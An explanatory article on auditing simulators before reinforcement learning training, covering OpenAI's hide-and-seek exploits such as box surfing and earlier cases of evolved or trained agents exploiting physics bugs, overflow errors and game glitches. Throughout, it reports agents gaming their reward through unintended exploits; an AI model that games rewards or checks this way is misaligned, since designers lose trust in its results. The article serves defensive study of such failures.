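# Auditing simulators for physics and rule exploits before training reinforcement learning agents

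## What does it mean to audit a simulator before training?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and reward. The software, called the agent, observes the state of some world, chooses an action, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the outcome. An episode is one complete play of the game or task, from reset to end, and training runs through a great many of them. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called the policy, which starts out close to random and which the training algorithm adjusts after each batch of episodes. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient*, a teaching page on one of the most basic of these algorithms, explains that the key idea is to raise the probability of actions that lead to a higher return (the reward added up over the episode) and lower the probability of actions that lead to a lower one.

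That procedure doesn't take into account what the designers wanted. The algorithm works only from the rewards and the record of actions, so a trick that earns reward becomes more likely whether or not anyone would approve of it, and the agent gets better at it with practice. Researchers do much of this training in simulation, where episodes run quickly. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. Their default set-up got through 132.3 million episodes in 34 hours, far more than any human tester could play. A search on that scale turns up strategies the designers never thought of. For example, the seekers surprised the people who had built the game by learning to ride across the arena on top of a box ("box surfing").

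An exploit is a behaviour that earns reward through something the environment's designers did not intend. The environment here consists of the physics engine and the objects, permitted actions, game rules and reward built on it. Designers usually learn about exploits by watching agents that have already trained. An audit searches for exploits before the main training run, and judging what it could find requires some knowledge of how simulators work.

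### How a simulator advances the world

Real objects move continuously. A physics engine, the software that computes how simulated bodies move and collide, cuts time into short steps and works out the state of the world at the end of each step from its state at the start. Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023), in *PHYFU*, a paper on testing such engines, write this as

sᵢ₊₁ = TS(sᵢ, τᵢ)

where s holds the positions and velocities of the bodies, τ is the outside force on them, and TS is the time-stepping function. A simulation consists of calling that function again and again.

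Each step follows a fixed order of work. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of documentation for the engine underneath the hide-and-seek game, lists 26 stages, which boil down to a handful of jobs. The engine works out where every body is. It runs collision detection, which means listing the bodies that touch or overlap. It adds up gravity, the pull of springs and joints, and the forces that come from the agent's own actions. Then it solves for the contact forces, the pushes that keep bodies from passing through one another. Last comes integration, which turns acceleration into a new velocity and the new velocity into a new position:

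v_new = v + h·a

x_new = x + h·v_new

Here h is the length of the step and a is the acceleration. With gravity rounded to 10 metres per second squared, a ball dropped from rest should fall 5 metres in one second. The recipe gives 5.5 metres with steps of a tenth of a second, and 5.05 metres with steps of a hundredth.

Simulated motion is usually slightly wrong, and the size of the error depends partly on the time step, which the user chooses. The MuJoCo documentation describes the time step as perhaps the most important parameter a user can adjust. A step that is too large makes the simulation unstable, but one that is too small wastes computing time, so a team running a hundred million episodes has a reason to prefer large steps.

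Simulators approximate contact even more roughly. MuJoCo lets bodies sink into each other slightly and then pushes them apart. Its documentation describes both this soft-contact model and the alternative hard-contact model as approximations to physical reality, each with its own weaknesses.

MuJoCo is deterministic, so an auditor who saves the full state just before a suspicious event can replay the event exactly on the same software version and machine architecture. Exact replay isn't guaranteed across versions, because tiny numerical differences grow quickly once bodies are in contact. An engine update may therefore remove or introduce an exploit that depends on a precise collision.

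### Where an exploit can lie

An environment has three layers. The bottom layer is the physics engine. The middle layer is the actions and rules, which define what the agent may do, when, and to which objects. In hide-and-seek, the agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and the hiders get a preparation phase while the seekers cannot move. The top layer is the reward, which in the same game is +1 or −1 depending on whether any seeker can see a hider, with a penalty of −10 for straying too far from the play area.

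Researchers in digital evolution know the bottom and top layers well. Their programs copy and randomly alter a population of candidate designs, and the designs that score best on a "fitness function" leave the most copies, so the fitness function serves as a reward. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2020) collected 32 anecdotes of evolved designs that surprised their makers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. Their headings include "misspecified fitness functions", where the score diverges from what the experimenter intended, and "unintended debugging", where evolution exploits an unknown bug in the simulator or the hardware. They think the first is probably the most common kind of surprise in the field. They have no separate heading for actions and rules, but that layer needs one because a fault there calls for a different sort of search.

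An engine error is a result of the physics engine that departs from the physics it should simulate. Here is an invented example. An engine moves a mass on a spring with a cruder recipe than the one above, explicit Euler, which updates the position with the old velocity:

x_new = x + h·v

v_new = v − h·ω²·x

The symbol ω stands for the spring's natural frequency. The energy of the system, per unit of mass, is ½(v² + ω²x²). Put the new values into that formula and the cross terms cancel, which leaves the old energy multiplied by (1 + h²ω²). The factor is always greater than one, so the spring gains energy from nowhere at every step. With h at 0.01 seconds and ω at 10 radians per second the gain is 1 per cent a step, and over a hundred steps, one simulated second, the energy grows about 2.7 times. A robot with springy legs in this engine can bounce on the spot for a few seconds and then clear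 any wall in the level. (MuJoCo does not offer explicit Euler, and its documentation calls the recipe with the new velocity strictly better.)

A design gap is an action or rule that works as coded but permits something its designers did not foresee. Suppose a driving game rewards progress along a road with a checkpoint every 200 metres. After a crash, the agent can request a reset, which moves the car to the nearest checkpoint. A car that crashes 99 metres past a checkpoint moves back 99 metres, but one that crashes 101 metres past it moves forward 99 metres to the next. An agent will eventually learn to crash just past the halfway point between checkpoints, so that resets carry it along almost half the road. The physics is correct and the reset command works as coded. The reward formula is also a rule, so design gaps also occur in the top layer.

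An auditor has to check physics exploits and rule exploits against different standards. Physics determines how the spring should behave, independently of the program, but the auditor still has to consider what the engine is meant to simulate, because MuJoCo lets a box sink very slightly into the floor by design. No textbook defines how the reset command should behave.

### Four ways to look

In code review, a person reads the environment's source code and settings to work out what each action and rule would let an agent do. The code doesn't have to run, so the reviewer can start before the environment is finished.

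A scripted probe is a short, hand-written test that puts the environment in a chosen state, performs chosen actions and checks the result. An auditor of the driving game might place the car 101 metres past a checkpoint, crash it, request a reset and compare the car's positions before and after the reset.

Fuzzing tests software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs and checks each result against an oracle, a rule that decides whether the result is wrong. Xiao and colleagues, for example, vary the starting states of simulated objects and check whether the engine's output agrees with basic physical laws.

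In automated play, a program plays the game before the main training run. It may choose random actions, use a search algorithm, or learn through a small training run. Someone then checks the unusual scores and recordings for play that nobody intended.

### When a method could have caught an exploit

No published study has run a full audit on a simulator and then compared the findings with the exploits agents later found. Claims that a method would have caught a particular exploit therefore usually have to rest on reasoning from the exploit's cause. This reasoning is easy to do badly, so it needs a standard.

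*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines testing as stimulating a system and observing its response. An oracle then accepts or rejects what the tester observed. An audit method must therefore produce the behaviour or, in code review, bring the relevant code to the reviewer's attention, and an oracle or a person must recognise the behaviour as unwanted.

A method can easily meet one condition and fail the other. Fuzzing only the physics engine underneath the driving game will never trigger the reset shortcut, even after a month, because the reset command belongs to the rules and the fuzzer never calls it. A random player in the full game will crash the car often and jump forward in about half of its resets, so the shortcut will occur thousands of times. It will still go unreported if the only automatic check is for software crashes.

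Testers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of reliably judging whether a program's output is correct, and the problem is severe in simulators. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) lists simulators, along with compilers and search engines, among the programs for which an oracle, a way to make that judgment, may not exist or may not be feasible to use. People usually simulate something, such as forty boxes tumbling down a ramp, because they don't already know exactly what should happen, so they often have no correct answer to compare with the output.

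Testers instead use partial oracles, which give a verdict on some inputs or some kinds of fault. The easiest to use is the implicit oracle, which covers failures that are wrong in any program, such as a crash. MuJoCo has a similar check built in. MuJoCo's *Simulation* describes functions that reset the simulation when a position, velocity or acceleration becomes invalid or too large. These functions stop a simulation that has blown up, but a spring that gains 1 per cent a step triggers them only once the numbers become enormous, and a robot could exploit the error to get over the wall long before then. They would also miss a car that jumps 99 metres, since its positions before and after the jump are both valid. Xiao and colleagues note that crashes are rare in physics engines anyway, so they based their oracle on physical laws.

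A physical law makes a better oracle, but somebody has to set the tolerance. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, and they note that oracles cannot in general be both. An energy check that allows a 5 per cent drift over a single step will pass the faulty spring, while a tolerance of one millionth will probably flag harmless rounding in half the scenes in the game. If somebody thinks to run the check over a whole simulated second, it works better, because the spring's energy nearly triples in that time.

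Design gaps are harder to catch because the obvious sources for an oracle all share the fault. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, sort oracles by where their authority comes from. One common source is the code itself. The tester records what the program does today and treats that as correct. They write that such an oracle catches later changes but not a bug that is already present. If the function in their running example, which identifies leap years, wrongly accepts 1900, a test that takes its expected answer from the function will accept 1900 too. A written specification is usually a better source, since it describes what the program should do. But the driving game's specification would require a reset to return the car to the nearest checkpoint, and the reset does that. The designers had not thought of the shortcut, so they neither mentioned it in the specification nor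 removed it from the game.

When automatic oracles fall short, Barr and colleagues call the human the final source of oracle information, because a person may know the informal expectations and norms that nobody wrote down. But people are slow and expensive, and they disagree. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the usual assumption that a software system has one true oracle, because one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. Two designers of the same game could disagree about whether the reset trick is cheating or good driving under the current rules, so the people whose game it is have to be the ones who recognize an exploit.

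### Hindsight

An auditor can meet both conditions and still cheat by using knowledge of the exploit to design the test. The scripted probe that crashes a car 101 metres past a checkpoint exposes the shortcut immediately, but it is worthless as evidence that scripted probes would have caught it, because nobody writes that probe without already suspecting the answer. A test therefore counts only if an auditor could have thought of it without knowing the exploit.

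Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected. They warn readers about hindsight bias, the human habit of overestimating how predictable an event was once it has happened. Many of their anecdotes make sense after the fact, and they ask readers to allow the original experimenters some leeway for not having predicted the outcomes.

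Carefully reading a simulator's code may not reveal everything it will do, even though the instructions are unambiguous. Theoretical computer science has long established that for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. No reviewer can therefore promise to foresee everything a trained agent will do. But a reviewer can still notice the word "nearest" in the reset function and wonder what happens past the halfway point.

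The experimenters' surprise also doesn't prove that an audit would have failed. The anecdotes come from people who were running experiments, and few of them seem to have been looking for loopholes at the time, so an auditor who was looking might well have found more.

The fairness rule is easiest to apply when a test follows from something the auditor already has, such as the conservation laws, the list of permitted actions, or already published bugs in other simulators. In the driving game, one fair test is to measure how far each command available to the agent can move it in one step. This test comes from the action list, doesn't mention checkpoints or crashes, and would find the 99-metre jump. It would also find every legitimate long move, so a person would have to review the results and decide which moves the designers meant to allow.

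## Which exploits did the hide-and-seek agents find, and what made each one possible?

The hide-and-seek experiment is a good first test for the audit methods because Baker and colleagues published the rules and the environment code, and openly described behaviour they had not wanted. They wanted to find out whether competition alone would lead agents to use tools. Agents earn no reward for touching a box or a ramp, so they learn to use these objects only because it helps them hide or seek.

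### The game

Each episode starts in a new arena with randomly placed, immovable walls and rooms. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. The arena also contains two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated. An episode lasts 240 time steps, and nobody scores during the preparation phase, which takes up the first 96. After that, each team shares the +1 or −1 described earlier at every step, so if even one hider is visible, every hider gets −1 and every seeker gets +1. The −10 penalty for straying applies outside an 18-metre square.

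The physics engine, MuJoCo, simulates each agent as a sphere. An agent can move, grab and lock at the same time. It moves by applying a horizontal force to itself and a torque that turns it. Grabbing binds the agent to the closest object for as long as the grab action stays on. Locking fixes an object in place, and only agents on the same team can unlock it. Grabbing and locking work only on objects that are nearby and in front of the agent.

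None of these actions pushes an agent upwards, so an agent on flat ground cannot jump. The boxes are also too high to climb without a ramp, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. A designer could reasonably have concluded that seekers could not get into a fort made of boxes unless there was a ramp beside the fort.

### Six stages

Whenever one of the two teams found a strategy that worked, the other came under pressure to counter it. Baker and colleagues call this an autocurriculum, a sequence of new challenges that competing agents create for one another as they improve, and they count six stages in it.

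| Stage | Episodes of training, roughly | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | from the start | Hiders flee and seekers follow |
| Fort building | 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them |
| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
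| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers ride a box to the fort |
| Surf defence | 458 million | Hiders lock every box before they build |

The last count comes from Quanta Magazine and the others from the paper. They show only roughly when each behaviour emerged. Quanta's figure for box surfing is almost 390 million episodes, and the 34-hour run mentioned earlier reached ramp defence about 22 million episodes later than the table shows.

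The first four stages did not surprise Baker and colleagues, who write that they originally believed ramp defence would be the last because it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. They had overlooked that the seekers could still use a locked ramp by bringing a box to it, even though they could no longer move the ramp to the fort. Learning to do this, and what to do next, took the seekers another 270 million episodes, more than twice as much training as all the earlier stages combined.

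Locking every box only partly protected the hiders from surfing. Teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to do it, and the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered this defence. Two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than one, and three locked 36 per cent more.

### Box surfing

In one episode the paper describes, a lone hider spends the preparation phase locking both ramps and shutting itself into a fort made of two boxes and an interior wall. The seeker then drags a square box next to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp, and jumps onto the box. It surfs on the box to the edge of the fort, high enough to see over walls on the way, and jumps inside.

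Agents could ride a box across the floor by standing on it and holding it while they moved. Baker and colleagues explain that the game's move action applies a forward push directly to the agent, whether or not it is on the ground. If the agent is holding the box beneath it, the box moves too. In reality, a person walks by pushing back against the floor, which pushes them forward. Someone who stands on a crate and heaves at its front edge pushes back on the crate just as hard with their feet, so the forces cancel and they cannot glide across the room.

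The arithmetic shows how little separates surfing from ordinary play. Call the agent's push F, the friction from the floor f, and the masses of the agent and the box m and M. While the grab holds the two together, they accelerate at

a = (F − f) / (m + M)

With an invented push of 100 newtons, friction of 40 newtons, a 10-kilogram agent and a 20-kilogram box, the acceleration is 2 metres per second squared. The same equation describes an agent on the floor dragging the box. The floor carries the weight of both in either case, so the friction is also about the same if the agent and the box slide about equally well. An agent strong enough to drag a box is therefore roughly strong enough to surf on one.

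Box surfing exploits a design gap in the middle layer, the actions and rules. It is not an engine error, because MuJoCo computes the right motion for the forces it receives. The move action imitates walking fairly well when the agent stands on something fixed, and the grab action is harmless when the agent stands beside the object. The exploit arises when the agent uses both on top of a box. The rule that an agent can grab only what is in front of it did not prevent this, evidently because the box underfoot counted as in front.

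Letting agents push themselves only while touching the floor would close the gap, but it would also strand them halfway up a ramp. Stopping an agent from grabbing whatever it is standing on would probably work better.

Box surfing was also easy to miss in the numbers. The team tracked how far boxes moved and how many the agents locked, and box movement rose slightly during the main phase of the game when surfing began. Surfing is much easier to see in the team's videos.

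### Launching from a ramp

The seekers found a second use for ramps. In a tweet of 17 September 2019, which The Sociable reproduced, OpenAI wrote that seekers who "run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle" can launch themselves upward. Packt Hub's report on the experiment describes the behaviour in almost the same words. A seeker that gains enough height can presumably land on the far side of the wall.

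OpenAI's tweet, post and paper give no root cause for the launch. The closest explanation is a general remark in the paper that agents exploited "inaccuracies of the physics simulations", with no example.

In another tweet from the same day, OpenAI wrote that the agents ended up using tools to "break our simulated physics". That tweet is about the series of six strategies, and the only exploit among them is box surfing, which the engine handled correctly. The quote therefore doesn't establish what happened at the ramp.

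The seekers' launch may come from a faulty contact force, or from correct physics acting on a push that was stronger than the designers realised. None of the agent's actions pushes it upwards, but that doesn't prove an engine error, because a real ball that rolls up a ramp fast enough also flies off the top. OpenAI's description doesn't make clear whether the seeker holds the ramp as it runs or charges up one that is already in place. Because the layer responsible is unknown, any claim that a particular audit method would have caught the launch depends on an assumption about its cause.

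### Forcing ramps out of the play area

If hiders lock a ramp at the edge of the arena, a seeker that brings a box can still use it. Some hiders prevented this by removing ramps from the play area altogether, which Packt Hub describes as abusing the contact physics. The seekers then have nothing to climb. A seeker that goes after a ramp risks the −10 penalty for straying, so the rule meant to keep agents in the arena may discourage seekers from undoing this exploit.

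The engine computes contact forces, so this exploit belongs in the bottom layer as an engine error. The evidence for that is one line from a list in a news report. It is probably stronger evidence than it seems, because the list very likely repeats OpenAI's wording. The neighbouring entry, on ramp launching, closely matches OpenAI's own tweet. But the line leaves out what the hiders physically did. They might have squeezed a ramp through a wall or thrown it over one, and an auditor would need different tests for each.

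The exploit also depended on a gap in the main game's published rules, which penalize agents for leaving the arena but not for removing objects from it. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler "quadrant" arena, with one room in the lower right corner and fixed interior walls, where both teams lose reward if they take an object outside the environment. They don't explain why they added that rule. Hiders cannot lock ramps in the quadrant arena, and they learned to drag the ramp into their room before blocking the doors.

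Such a penalty would leave the faulty contact force in the engine but remove the reason to use it. Designers who cannot repair their physics engine can sometimes make an exploit unrewarding instead, if they know about it.

### Running off behind a box

Hiders are rewarded for staying out of sight, which they can do by running away fast enough and far enough with something to hide behind. Packt Hub reports that when OpenAI gave no explicit negative reward for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases learned to take a box and run with it endlessly. The paper also mentions hiders leaving the environment "while shielding themselves with boxes".

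The hider grabs a box, keeps it between itself and the seekers, and heads outward with a head start of up to 96 steps. The physics is correct, and the grab action works as designed. The gap is in the top layer, because the designers wanted a contest inside an arena but the reward measured only visibility.

OpenAI closed this gap with the −10 penalty outside the 18-metre square. A hider can earn at most +1 per step, so it would need ten steps at that maximum to make up for a single penalty. Packt Hub's report suggests that the team had seen hiders run off in training without the penalty. If this happened only "in rare cases", an auditor could easily miss it in a few short training runs.

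The penalty stopped hiders from leaving the square but not from using boxes as shields. In some stripped-down arenas without walls, hiders still learned to run away behind a moving box, which Baker and colleagues call a less sophisticated strategy. Much the same behaviour seems to count as an exploit outside the square and as mediocre play inside it. An auditor who saw a hider running behind a box would have to know what the designers counted as an exploit, or ask them to decide.

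### Walling in the frozen seekers

The fifth behaviour comes from a variant that the paper's appendix calls the food protection game. Fifty food pellets lie in the central part of a walled arena with no interior rooms. Two seekers try to collect them, and each pellet earns both seekers +3. Three hiders lose whatever the seekers gain, and they can use seven elongated boxes. Only the hiders can move for the first 100 steps of each 200-step episode, both teams can move for the next 40, and only the seekers can move for the last 60.

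Baker and colleagues designed this game hoping the hiders would build one large fort over as much of the food as possible, but the hiders never did. After about 70 billion samples of training (some 350 million episodes, if a sample is one time step), they had learned to build a small fort around the seekers instead. Two hiders find the frozen seekers during the preparation phase and push them into a corner. The third follows at a distance and, once they finish pushing, quickly grabs a box and closes off the corner without blocking its teammates' way out. The hiders also learned to use two boxes for the wall, which makes it harder for the seekers to escape.

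This is a design gap in the actions and rules. The designers stopped the seekers from acting during the preparation phase, apparently assuming this would keep them in place, but other agents could still push them. Pinning the seekers to the floor would have closed the gap. The same team did pin an agent in place in a separate memory test, where it had to watch boxes slide past.

The food game also had a boundary penalty, and the team tried three versions. The original deducted 1 point from hiders that came too close to the wall after the preparation phase, to keep them near the food. Without the penalty, the hiders learned to trap the seekers in half as many samples (35 billion), and one hider stayed inside the little fort with them. When the penalty applied for the whole episode, the hiders could no longer follow the seekers into the corner without losing points. They stayed near the centre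 and used an elongated box as a pole to push the seekers away, which took 140 billion samples to learn, twice as many as in the original version.

The penalty changed the details and timing of the behaviour but never prevented it, because it applied to where the hiders stood, while the exploit depended on where the seekers ended up. The −10 penalty in the main game worked better against running away, because a hider has to be outside the square to do that. The main game freezes its seekers in the same way, yet none of the six stages involves pushing them around. The same rule can apparently be harmless in one game and make an exploit possible in another, so an auditor can't assume a rule is safe because it caused no trouble last time.

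### Is box surfing a bug or a strategy?

Baker and colleagues' results list box surfing as the fifth of six stages of emergent skill, making it part of their evidence that competition produces tool use. Their closing discussion also gives it as the first example of agents exploiting "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", and calls for research into ways of generating environments without such unwanted behaviours.

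Surfing can reasonably be called a strategy. The seekers used only the actions the designers had given them, and surfing did not wreck the game because the hiders could counter it and eventually learned to. The experimenters were also looking for unexpected behaviour. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected surfing but that it was exciting when it happened. Part of the behaviour would also make sense in a real building, where a person who found the only ramp bolted down at the far end of a hall might well carry a crate over to it and step across for a better view.

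A person who climbed onto the crate would be stuck there. The ride to the fort makes the strategy so effective, and it depends entirely on a push that no real body could produce. The researchers claim that their agents learn physically grounded, human-relevant skills, and Quanta reports that they take the unexpected behaviours as proof that their system can discover new tasks in a setting with real-world rules. Surfing is poor support for these claims, because a robot that had learned it in simulation could not make a real box move by standing on it.

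Outside writers mostly focused on the unintended behavior. According to a 2019 article on the World Economic Forum's site, the seekers exploited "an unintended feature of the game world". OpenAI makes a similar admission in its own post, describing some of the six strategies as ones "we did not know our environment supported".

Box surfing can be both an exploit and a clever strategy, and how designers respond to it is a separate question. OpenAI penalised hiders for running away, which would have left the seekers with nobody to find. It left box surfing in the published game and reported no penalty aimed at ramp launching. The team described trapping the seekers as a surprising, extremely efficient strategy, and hiders kept using it under every version of the boundary penalty the team tried. OpenAI seems to have tolerated exploits that made the contest more interesting and blocked the one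 that ended it, although it never states such a policy.

Before training, the useful finding would have been a plain description, such as "an agent can stand on a box, grab it and drive it around", so that the team could judge whether this was a bug. If they had decided it was and fixed it, the seekers could not have surfed and the hiders would not have needed to defend against it. Unless the agents had found something else, the paper would have reported four stages instead of six.

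## Which other simulator bugs have evolved and trained agents exploited?

At most two of the five hide-and-seek exploits came from the physics engine, so that experiment alone shows little about how engines fail. Researchers have reported such failures since the 1990s, often as asides in work on other topics. Similar faults occur in simulators that different people wrote for different purposes, so the old reports are useful to anyone auditing a new simulator.

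Many famous stories of cheating agents involve no simulator bug. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Karl Sims (1994) evolved simulated animals built from jointed blocks, several hundred at a time, for tasks such as swimming or walking. Lehman and colleagues recount that when he scored land creatures by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, he got tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of which somersaulted to keep their speed up. Real towers also gather speed as they topple, so the engine simulated the fall correctly. The fault was in the score, which Sims fixed by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

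In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use one term for both badly chosen scores and simulator bugs. They argue that the underlying problem with a simulator bug is the designer's false assumption about the physics, which the agent can exploit. That is a fair description of the designer's mistake, but an auditor still needs to separate scoring problems from bugs. The tower would fall over even in a perfect engine, so no test of the physics could have revealed the problem.

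### Errors that build up from step to step

Sims's swimmers did expose a fault in his engine. He rewarded them for speed through simulated water, and some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly. According to Lehman and colleagues, his simulator at first used a simple Euler method, a crude form of time-stepping that can make a spring gain energy. It worked well for typical motion, but errors could accumulate in faster motion. The twitching creatures gained energy from those errors and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

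This trick works well with small parts. In the system Sims published, a joint's strength grew with the cross-section of the parts, and their mass grew with volume. Halving every dimension of a part leaves it with about a quarter of the strength but an eighth of the mass, so its joint can give it roughly twice the acceleration.

Sims's published system used a more accurate method that estimates its own error and adjusts its step length. He kept some of the failures, and his video includes bloopers in which creatures cheat in unexpected ways. He also warned that evolving creatures will inevitably exploit any bug that leaks energy, even a rounding error, and later researchers often repeat this warning. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics engine, though not necessarily a practical one.

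Using a commercial physics engine did not solve the problem. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000, using the commercial engine MathEngine. They rewarded creatures for movement and generally used a time step of 0.05 seconds. Sims typically took one to five steps every thirtieth of a second, so his longest usual step was about 0.033 seconds.

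Some of the new creatures evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve in steps that long. Errors accumulated until the engine could no longer find forces to hold the joints together. It then computed wrong velocities and the creature "exploded", with its body parts flying in random directions. Taylor and Massey had already tried to limit the forces at the joints. They now counted the engine's warnings for each creature and stopped the simulation when there were too many. They also checked for very high speeds. These checks ran during evolution and limited the effects of the fault, but did not fix it.

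Taylor and Massey do not report that any creature scored highly by exploding, so their account is stronger evidence that the engine was unreliable than that creatures exploited it. But they scored most runs by how far a creature's centre of mass had moved, which flying body parts could easily change. They later found stability weaknesses in other engines, including Havok, and concluded that evolution would almost inevitably run into them.

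Thomas Ray, a researcher who used the same version of MathEngine, welcomed the explosions. He chose by eye which creatures would breed, and picked some whose body parts flew apart and then came back together. The engine's physics were still wrong, but the behaviour was no longer an exploit because Ray wanted it.

### Bodies that overlap

Many engines check for contact only once per step, so a fast-moving body can already be inside another when the engine detects the contact. The engine then pushes it out, and several of the best-known exploits get their energy from that push.

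Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, built from small cells, to travel across the ground. Lehman and colleagues explain that the simulator saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved with only a few cells, and the long time steps let their lowest cells sink into the ground between steps. The engine then pushed those cells back up, which made the robots vibrate and move quickly across the floor.

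A longer step lets the robot gain much more energy this way. A cell falling at a given speed sinks ten times as deep if the step is ten times as long. If the correcting force acts like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of the depth, so the robot gains about a hundred times as much. The designers had, in effect, made the simulation's accuracy depend on the robot's body. They responded by raising the minimum size, increasing the damping on contact with the ground and changing how the step was calculated.

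When Sims rewarded jumping, some of his creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered a fault in the collision code that threw them into the air. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar case from a 2019 YouTube video, in which a walker hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *Specification Gaming Examples*, the public list that goes with their article, attributes this to a quirk of the Box2D engine, in which one leg clips into the other and phantom forces push the body along.

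NERO was a 2005 video game in which players trained robots and set up walls for them to walk around. During development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to "a little-known bug" in the Torque game engine, which NERO's developers had to work around. Someone evidently knew about the bug already, so a search of Torque's known faults might have found it before training.

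*AI Finds A Way* (2026) adds a detail missing from OpenAI's account of the hiders who removed ramps from the arena. They pushed the ramp into a corner at just the right angle, and it went through the wall. This supports treating the behaviour as an engine error, which auditors can check for by pushing objects into corners at different angles.

In *EC surprising us again*, a post from the University of Tsukuba dated 4 March 2026, a supervisor describes a student who was evolving virtual soft robots with a standard genetic algorithm. The student's graph of the best score in each generation started low, rose and levelled off, as it should when the algorithm works. The supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the robot flying away. The post attributes this to a bug in the physics simulation but does not identify it, so the bug may or may not involve contact.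 Lehman and colleagues recommend that researchers regularly watch their simulated solutions, and here the video revealed a problem that the scores did not.

Contact errors can also make a correct policy fail. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) reports tests of more than ten robot-control models on simulated tasks. The policy often put an object in the right place, but the simulator then threw it out again. A fixed threshold in the collision detection of PhysX, a current physics engine, had produced a false contact. No policy gained reward from this error, so it was not an exploit, but a policy rewarded for moving objects quickly might learn to use it.

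### Ordinary software faults

Some exploits in physical simulations have little to do with physics. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control a system that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A high score required a rapid stop with little stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot.

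Lehman and colleagues write that Feldt expected to wait many generations for good solutions, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. This made him suspicious. He found no bugs in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. The evolved programs were creating forces too large for the memory set aside to store them, which made the stored value overflow and roll over to zero. The simulator therefore sometimes treated an enormous force as no force at all and awarded a perfect score.

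In a 2021 entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a reinforcement learning algorithm also caused an overflow error by making a simulated runner called Half Cheetah move too fast. The runner's reward was for forward velocity, and the environment ran on MuJoCo, the physics engine also used for hide-and-seek.

In the same year as Feldt's experiment, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network whose output could represent huge coordinates. Networks that opened with an extremely distant move won many games because the other programs expanded their record of the board to include it, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

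The faulty code belonged to the opponents, which are part of the network's environment. An auditor who checked only the board and the rules would have missed it. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a related case from 2008, in which computer players for a strategy game evolved ways to crash the game. Players that lost were more likely to drop out of the population, so crashing the game was safer than losing.

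William Punch worked with physicists to search for new forms of carbon whose atoms had low-energy arrangements. The search scored each arrangement using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms, and it placed every atom at the same point in space. After the physicists patched the model, the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues classify this as a case of a badly specified score, whereas *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes it to an edge case in the physics model. Both descriptions fit because the same calculation served as the physics and the score.

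Training can also reveal a software fault that makes the task harder. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving networks to steer a simulated robot arm towards a target in a newly modified simulator, and evolution took five times as long as before. Watching the arm, they found that its main motor was disabled. The networks had still learned to reach the target by turning the elbow slowly one way and whipping it back, so that the whole robot swung round.

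### Glitches in commercial games

Video games are a tougher test, because people have often played them for decades before an agent is trained on them. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks on eight Atari games with a simple evolution strategy. In each generation they made 798 randomly altered copies of a network, played one episode with each and blended the best 50 into the next network.

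One of these games was Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. A network completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to almost a million before the time limit, but the game did not move on to the second level. The three researchers write that they do not know why. Lehman and colleagues add that the previous record was around 24,000 and that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, had not heard of the bug.

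Even the network that triggered the bug did so unreliably. It scored low in 22 of its 30 evaluation runs, which differed only in their starting conditions. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three networks with this algorithm for the equivalent of five hours on 800 processors. One averaged about 263,000 points, and the other two averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. After the equivalent of one hour, none had averaged more than 8,000. So the bug appeared in one of the three long runs and in none of the short ones. Sims's "inevitably" looks too strong for a bug like this, at least within the training time available to most researchers.

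The same experiment produced another Q*bert trick, but published accounts of it differ. The agent waits until an enemy is beside it and jumps off the platform, and the enemy follows and dies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life but earns enough points from the kill to gain a new one, so it can keep repeating the cycle. Lehman and colleagues describe a known bug in which the game fails to count the jump as a lost life. The trick therefore exploits a design gap in rules that work as coded in the original account, but a programming error in the later one. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both papers.

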